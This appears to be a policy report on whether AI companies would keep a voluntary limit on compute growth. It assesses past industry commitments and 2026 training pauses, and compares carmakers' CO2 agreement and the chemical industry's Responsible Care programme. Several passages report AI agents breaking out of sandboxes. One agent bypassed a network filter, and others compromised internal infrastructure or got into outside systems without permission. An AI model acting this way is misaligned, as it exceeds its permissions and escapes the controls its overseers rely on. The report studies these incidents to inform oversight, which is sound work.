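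Sacks proposed a different test, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that refusing would reveal a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The test is too harsh, because even a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone if it expected its rivals to take its customers. A fairer test would be whether the companies would accept a limit that gave them no advantage over newcomers, with open membership, an outside evaluator and faster permitted growth for companies that are behind.

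## How AI companies have kept earlier commitments

A company that signs a growth limit gives up nothing until the limit stops a training run it wants to do. The best evidence of what it would do then is how it has treated its earlier promises. None of those promises limited the growth of compute, but the same four questions apply to all of them: whether anyone could measure compliance, whether there was a deadline, whether anyone outside the company checked, and what the company did once the promise became hard to keep.

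| Commitment | Measurable? | Deadline? | Outside check? | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute for alignment (2023) | Partly; a percentage without a counting rule | July 2027 | None arranged | Leaders refused the team's requests for chips, according to staff |
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly not | None | None arranged; researchers scored them later | Companies did best on promises that cost them little |
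| Seoul promise to publish a safety framework (2024) | Yes | February 2025 | Yes, by nonprofits | 12 of 20 companies had published by December 2025 |
| Companies' own pledges to pause | Partly; each company sets its own thresholds | None | Limited | Four companies weakened or dropped them |
| White House Accord (2026) | Partly | None | Yes, by an auditor | Too early to tell |

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

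The closest precedent for a compute limit dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Like a compute limit, this was a public commitment to a definite quantity of compute, but it set a minimum for safety research rather than a maximum for training.

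OpenAI's 20% promise applied only to the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. If OpenAI's capacity grew by 2.5× a year, that amount would equal 8% of its compute after one year and about 0.5% after four.

The schedule was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over the four years. The plan could have been 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The first plan would have given the team four times as much compute as the second.

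Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said senior executives routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

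The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when the other co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account would mean that a public promise depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues, and the second that OpenAI never budgeted for it. In both cases, nobody was responsible for making sure the team got its compute.

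That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the promise (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). On 1 August Altman posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

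OpenAI has some grounds for saying that the 20% was not meant only for the new team. The opening lines of the announcement tie the 20% to that team's effort, but further down OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. The change from superintelligence alignment to safety in general is harder to defend. In the same announcement, OpenAI treated the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If that work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its promise with work it was already doing.

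Strictly speaking, OpenAI hasn't broken the promise yet, because the four years run until July 2027. Any long commitment without interim figures is hard to judge before its deadline. With the base in chip-hours, an amount for each year and a list of the work that counts, an assessor would have found the missing compute at the first annual check. A growth limit has a new figure every year, so a company couldn't postpone compliance in the same way, but signatories would still have to agree in advance on what counts.

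### The 2023 White House commitments

In the same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to protect their models' weights (parameters) from theft, and to label AI-generated content. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Nobody set deadlines or arranged to monitor what the companies did.

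Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored each of the 16 companies using evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

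The companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Average scores for individual commitments varied even more widely.

| What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
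| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team their models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. The item ranks last with either average, and most companies scored zero on it.

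The top score is partly an artefact, because half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, and most of those passed without doing anything. The eight that do still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment, and many of them follow a shared technical standard for marking content.

Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know what a product can do. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

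A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, but it could have had excellent security that it didn't describe. Still, for each security item, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

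The high scores also don't show that the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. A company could likewise have a perfect record under a limit that allowed more growth than it had already planned.

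Vague wording made compliance harder to judge. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, mainly because the commitments were ambiguous and it was unclear how they applied to each company. Companies promised to protect children, for instance, without saying what would count as doing so. The researchers gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

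Companies also interpreted the wording in their own favour. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Salesforce cited its payments to people who find security flaws, but didn't say whether these covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues accepted neither claim. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would be enough to show it was met, and have companies report publicly on what they did.

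The scope of the commitments was a problem too. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a signatory whose models never exceeded that level had no obligations. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own most advanced model, much like a growth limit with a separate baseline for each company.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

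In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a promise that was much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and which ones it would consider intolerable. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, said the companies would publish the frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed later.

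Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date, and nonprofits soon did. The Midas Project (2025), which ran a public tracker of the commitments, reported shortly after the deadline that most of the original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The test was strict, because a company that published a framework still failed if it left out one required element.

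By the end of that year, companies had a better record on the simpler task of publishing a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These were 12 of the 20 signatories, including 10 of the original 16. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such policy, among them Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and Minimax. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

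The largest American developers kept this promise, at least in form. This kind of promise is also the easiest to keep, because writing a framework takes staff time but doesn't delay a model or give customers a reason to leave. Several companies had already published one before the Seoul summit. METR states that including a document in its index does not mean it endorses the contents.

The Seoul text also contained a far more demanding promise, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company couldn't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. As reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the promise applies only "in the extreme", after the company has tried to reduce the risks and judged that too much risk remains.

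This second promise is closer to a growth limit, because it could stop a training run. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments if it considers this appropriate, and decides whether a model has reached them. A company with high thresholds could keep the promise while training a model that a rival with lower thresholds would have to abandon. Compliance is also harder to check than for the first promise, because outsiders need access to the model and the evidence, as METR had at Anthropic.

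### How companies rewrote their pledges to pause

Some companies had made similar promises on their own before Seoul. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, omits that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

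Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is reasonable and fits the prisoner's dilemma, but it was just as true in 2023. By 2026, the pledge was much more likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

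OpenAI included a different kind of exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

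Outsiders can monitor OpenAI's exception more easily than Anthropic's, because it begins with a rival's public release and ends with an announcement. Anthropic's exception depends on the size of its lead, which nobody can measure reliably. In both policies, the company that would benefit from an exception also decides whether the conditions are met.

Conditions like Anthropic's also fail in a close race, when a pause would matter most. If two developers are three weeks apart and each has promised to pause only if it is well ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous its models are.

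The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

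The reviewers described the changes as moving the goalposts. Axios points out that the reviewers are not neutral, because the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and several panel members share its concerns. That is a good reason for caution about the grades, which involve a lot of judgement. It matters less for the finding about the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

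A company that openly revises its own policy isn't breaking it. Anthropic acted openly in February, and both it and OpenAI held back some of their training later in the year. But a shared limit mainly has to assure rivals that each company will keep to it, and a pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes burdensome gives them little assurance.

An agreement could deal with this by requiring signatories to give six months' notice before exceeding the limit. Rivals could use that time to prepare larger runs of their own, so a company that gave notice would lose the periods of undetected advantage that make breaking the limit attractive in the repeated game. A company that exceeded the limit without notice couldn't present the breach as a change of policy.

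The conditions about competitors also suggest that companies might accept a shared limit. Companies say they set these conditions because they are uncertain about what their rivals will do, and an evaluator at every company would remove that uncertainty.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

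1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

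The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it includes outside checking. But the two-page document sets no deadline for putting the layers in place and no penalty for a company that never builds them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

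Parts of the commitment are easy to verify, such as whether a company has a board committee and an outside auditor. Whether the controls work is much harder to check, although a serious failure may become public. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If a company reported another such case, it would be evidence that the first layer had failed.

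Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators, which fits the third layer. The accord explains little of this, because both companies had already pledged to do it about two weeks before they signed. So far, Anthropic has kept its pledge more fully than OpenAI.

Because the accord sets no limit on pace, a company could build all four layers and still increase its training compute tenfold in a year. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period limits pace slightly, but the company adopted it separately from the accord. If the six companies added a growth limit to the accord, they could have the outside auditors check the compute totals and report any breach to the board committees.

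## What happened when companies held back their own training

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed planned training, although no law or agreement required them to. These delays are the closest anyone has come to trying a limit on compute, though neither company was following one.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it traced the compromise to the Hugging Face incident. It shut down its training container service, which runs code in isolated compartments, and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

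OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the pause had lasted two weeks and was already over. Some research had continued under the new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the company first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experiments. If the hold on the large run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

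Meanwhile, OpenAI had found another reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced preliminary evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. From then on, Astra could run only in the company's most secure research environments, and eleven days later many workloads were still waiting to move there. OpenAI was still able to release Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the large run, because the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of the model.

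Almost all of this comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, but this confirms only what OpenAI told the government.

### Where the chips went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's 7 August restrictions changed its allocation of GPUs, the chips used for training, among its reinforcement learning workloads. In the week after the restrictions, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

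These three figures are enough to work out how large the Astra-class work had been. If *a* is its share of the allocation before the restrictions, the other models had a share of 1 − *a*, and:

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

This gives *a* ≈ 0.255, or about a quarter. For every 1,000 GPUs in the workloads OpenAI studied, the change was roughly as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
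| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total therefore fell by only 2–3%, which fits OpenAI's description of it as "largely unchanged". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the compute as having "moved rather than stopped".

OpenAI did use less compute when it shut down a service that many projects relied on. That shutdown, on 20 July, caused what OpenAI calls a sharp decline in compute for reinforcement learning, and the 59.2% was a further fall. Most of the Astra-class compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. When OpenAI restricted only one class of models, researchers mostly found other work for the chips.

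Companies that held back training had good reason to keep their chips in use, because idle chips still cost money. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with contracts like these saves very little by leaving chips unused during a pause.

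The August restrictions still achieved OpenAI's aim of keeping Astra out of insecure environments, and Astra-class work fell by more than half. The chips that moved were also training or testing other models, which didn't raise the same concerns. But the measurement is a warning for a growth limit, because chips freed from a large run can still help a company build a better model later. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and suggested that discussions about pacing should also cover how companies use the compute freed by new controls.

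The 85% figure itself is weak evidence because it comes from one company in one week and doesn't cover pretraining. It is also unclear how much of the additional work on other models was safety research. Over several months, a company might find more uses for its spare chips or run out of useful experiments.

### OpenAI's wider pause in September

In late September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic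 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

This pause covered more activities than the one in July, but it applied only to the most capable models, so OpenAI could again have moved chips to weaker ones. The pause had probably ended by mid-November, when OpenAI agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run to date. This evidence is indirect because the run may have started before the pause.

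### Anthropic's postponement

In August, Anthropic said that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by early September, it had temporarily suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, after its models got into outside computer systems during tests.

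On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its model weights against theft. In the same section, which covers business risks, it warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

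On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei gave safety as the reason for what appears to be the same delay. He wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. Amodei also said Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

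The two accounts are compatible, but in October Anthropic gave only protection against theft as its reason, and in November it added alignment. Some news reports made the delay sound more dramatic than it was. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had paused training for more than a month. By Amodei's dates, the run wasn't due to start until November, so Anthropic could not have paused it in October.

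Anthropic used the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is only about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, but the first came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that do most to make models more capable. If the staff don't move back in January, their absence could slow Anthropic for longer than the postponed run does.

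The delay did not affect Anthropic's products. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that all current models remained available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin training. Outsiders also can't confirm the dates, but Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible than an ordinary announcement, although investors would have trouble proving that Anthropic had invented a start date for training. METR's team inside Anthropic is better placed to check the dates.

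### How much compute growth a delay is worth

If the largest training run grows by 5× a year, a company that delays by *t* years falls behind the trend by a factor of 5ᵗ. A six-week delay (6/52 of a year) gives a factor of about 1.2. The table shows the factors for the other delays.

| Delay | Length | Factor behind a 5× trend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 1.06 |
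| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | up to 39 days | up to 1.19 |
| Anthropic's postponement, at the minimum | 6 weeks | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's postponement, if it ran from 1 November to 31 January | 13 weeks | 1.5 |
| A growth limit of 2× a year | equal to 30 weeks of delay every year | 2.5 every year |

The figures for OpenAI are generous, because the 5× trend is for all training compute and OpenAI held back only reinforcement learning.

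The main difference between a delay and a limit on growth is that a delay happens once. If a company delays training by six weeks and then returns to growing its compute 5× a year, its compute stays a factor of 1.2 below where it would have been. Under a limit of 2× a year, the company would fall further behind every year. To match that limit through delays alone, Anthropic would have to postpone its training by six weeks about five times a year.

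Even 1.2 may be too high, because a company can keep buying chips while it waits. If its capacity grows by 2.5× a year, it has 11% more chips after six weeks. It could then do an 11% larger run in the same number of days, which would leave it about 8% behind the trend. Its training methods would normally improve during the wait too, although Anthropic may have slowed this by moving staff to safety work.

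Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, even though training compute grows by a factor of only 1.2 in that time. If every company observed the delay, none would lose its lead.

Ordinary safety work can use as much compute as a developer would forgo by delaying. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If the same overhead applied to a whole training run, the developer would need 1.2 times as much compute for the same result, which again equals about six weeks of growth in training compute. In practice the overhead applies to only part of a run, but it recurs with every run.

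### Whether the delays show that companies can hold back

The delays show that a leading AI company can stop important training at short notice and survive. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it put its largest planned run on hold when competitors were close. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that any frontier developer would do this without a legal order.

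But OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other companies' systems and its own. A company would probably do that even if it had no interest in limiting compute growth. A growth limit would require the company to hold back a training run when nothing had gone wrong and the chips were ready. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would keep to such a limit.

Anthropic's postponement is better evidence, because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic also disclosed the delay as a business risk less than a month before its shares began trading, when it had a strong incentive to look like a fast-growing company. Investors don't seem to have minded. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over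 safety concerns*. But the essay may have caused little of that rise. Tech Trenches points out that the shares were joining major stock indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

The autumn releases that critics point to are compatible with a sincere delay by Anthropic, because a growth limit wouldn't stop a company from selling models it had already trained. They do mean that the delay hasn't yet cost Anthropic any sales. It will lose sales in 2027 if its next model comes out later than a rival's, and it may then be less willing to wait again. Anthropic has accepted longer delays to releases, however. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months.

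It matters more that both companies acted alone. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does. He thinks the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The postponement suggests he slightly overstates this, since Anthropic did wait without asking anyone else to. But it waited only six weeks, and a company that believes its survival depends on keeping up is unlikely to give up a factor of 2.5 in compute every year on its own.

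Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted pacing that was predictable and verifiable across the frontier, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability would help rivals as much as the public. A competitor willing to wait too could hardly have planned for it in 2026. OpenAI gave the length of its summer pause only after the pause ended, and Anthropic has not set a date by which its postponement will end.

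## Voluntary limits in other industries

European carmakers have shared a numerical limit, which AI companies have never done. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members would cut the average emissions of the new cars they sold in the European Union to 140 grams of CO₂ per kilometre by 2008. The 1995 average was 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*, so the target required a cut of about a quarter. Keeping the promise, like keeping a limit on compute, could reduce a company's sales, because many customers wanted bigger and more powerful cars.

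### The European carmakers' agreement

Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), ACEA's members were to try to reach an average of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and ACEA would then review whether they could get towards 120 grams by 2012. The Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA's members missed the 2008 target or made too little progress, unless the causes were beyond their control. It also wanted equivalent promises from other manufacturers, and the Japanese and Korean associations soon agreed to reach 140 grams by 2009. ACEA's members therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to outsiders.

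Each year, EU governments sent the European Commission data on newly registered cars, so the monitoring didn't depend on carmakers' own totals. The table shows some of the averages from the Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Grams of CO₂ per kilometre | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (European) | 170.4 | 163.7 | 160.8 | 158.1 | 153.3 |
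| Japanese association | 180.9 | 173.3 | 162.5 | 160.5 | 154.8 |
| Korean association | 185.5 | 180.0 | 165.4 | 161.3 | 150.8 |

ACEA's members missed the target by 13.3 grams. Between 2000 and 2008 they cut their average by 17.1 grams, a little over half of the 30.4 grams they needed. The official test had changed since they made the promise, but correcting for this moves the 2008 result by only about one gram.

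The intermediate target was too easy to give much warning. Members had reached 168.2 grams by 2001, two years early, but meeting the 2003 target would still have left them 25 to 30 grams to cut in five years. A compute agreement with a single distant ceiling could fail in the same way.

Progress slowed to about one gram a year between 2003 and 2006. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law (European Parliament, 2007), and ACEA's average fell by 7.5 grams between 2006 and 2008. The timing suggests that the threat worked better once the Commission began to act on it. But carmakers plan their models years ahead, and the Commission thought the economic crisis might explain some of the record fall in 2008.

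The industry also achieved some of its reduction by selling more diesel cars rather than by improving its cars. Diesels emitted less CO₂ on average, and their share of new registrations rose from 31% in 2000 to 51% in 2008. If average emissions for each fuel had stayed at their 2000 levels, this switch alone would have lowered the average for all new cars by about 3 grams, out of a total fall of 19. Average engine power rose from 77 kilowatts in 2002 to 84 in 2008, which offset some of the gains from better engines.

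The 140-gram target applied to ACEA as a whole, so no single company had broken the promise. Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) reports that the campaign group Transport and Environment found large differences between carmakers. A collective target gives each carmaker little reason to try harder. If a company that sells a tenth of the members' cars cuts its own average by 10 grams, the collective average falls by only one gram, and its rivals get as much credit as it does. The threat of legislation was also collective, since a law would apply to every company, including those that had done well.

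### The law that replaced it

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave each car manufacturer its own CO2 target, using a formula that allowed heavier cars to emit more. The targets were meant to bring the average for all new cars down to 130 grams per kilometre. They covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, and the Commission had to publish every manufacturer's result.

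Companies that exceeded their targets had to pay a penalty for each car sold. Until 2018, the penalty was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. From 2019, it was €95 for every gram. A company that sold a million cars at 5 grams over its target would have paid €235 million in 2015 and €475 million in 2019.

Manufacturers could also form a pool and meet a joint target if they let any other manufacturer join on reasonable terms. Pool members could share information only about their average emissions, their targets and the number of cars registered. AI companies could adopt a similar limit on information sharing to reduce their antitrust risk.

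The threat of legislation was real, but more than two years passed between the Commission's announcement and the regulation, and the targets applied in full only seven years after ACEA's deadline. At the recent rate, training compute for frontier models grows 25-fold in two years, so a government that took that long to legislate would be regulating a very different industry.

### Emissions in the test and on the road

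All these figures come from a laboratory test in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Carmakers can tune a car to do well in the test without saving as much fuel on the road, and independent comparisons have found that the gap between test and road emissions widened over the years. For example, if road emissions were 10% above the test result in 2000 and 20% above it in 2008, ACEA's average on the road would have fallen from about 187 grams to 184, and nearly all of the measured improvement would have occurred only in the test.

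The 2009 EU regulation required a review of the emissions test so that it would reflect what cars actually emit. Limits on AI capability or training compute would also depend on measures that companies can game. An agreement should therefore set out how its measure can change and how to adjust the limit to match. The European Commission made this kind of adjustment with its correction for the new emissions test.

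### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code required them to keep reducing waste and emissions, but the programme set no numerical target, so each company decided how much to cut.

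Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time researchers first tested the programme. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. The study used emissions that 3,606 facilities had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production. A facility counted as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted,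 and a company counted as improving if this difference shrank over time.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions even if the programme had contributed nothing. This is a good reason to compare signatories of a compute limit with the industry trend as well as with their own past.

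King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse. When they controlled for permanent differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But that method relied on the few companies that joined or left, so it provided little evidence about those that were members throughout.

Later research found clearer evidence that membership increased pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of companies that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

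The programme seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. AI companies may likewise be more reliable about securing their models against theft, which protects their business, than about giving up a larger training run.

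The programme also helped its members in a way that didn't depend on their polluting less. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one company did less harm to other chemical companies after Responsible Care began. Companies might value a compute agreement that similarly improved the reputation of everyone who signed, even if it didn't slow any of them down.

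### Outside certification

The association later made the programme stricter. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

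These results are discouraging for the idea that embedded evaluators alone can make a voluntary limit work. A likely reason is that a certifier can approve a company's management system without requiring any particular level of emissions. Evaluators of a compute limit would have a number to check, but the company would also need to face some consequence for exceeding it.

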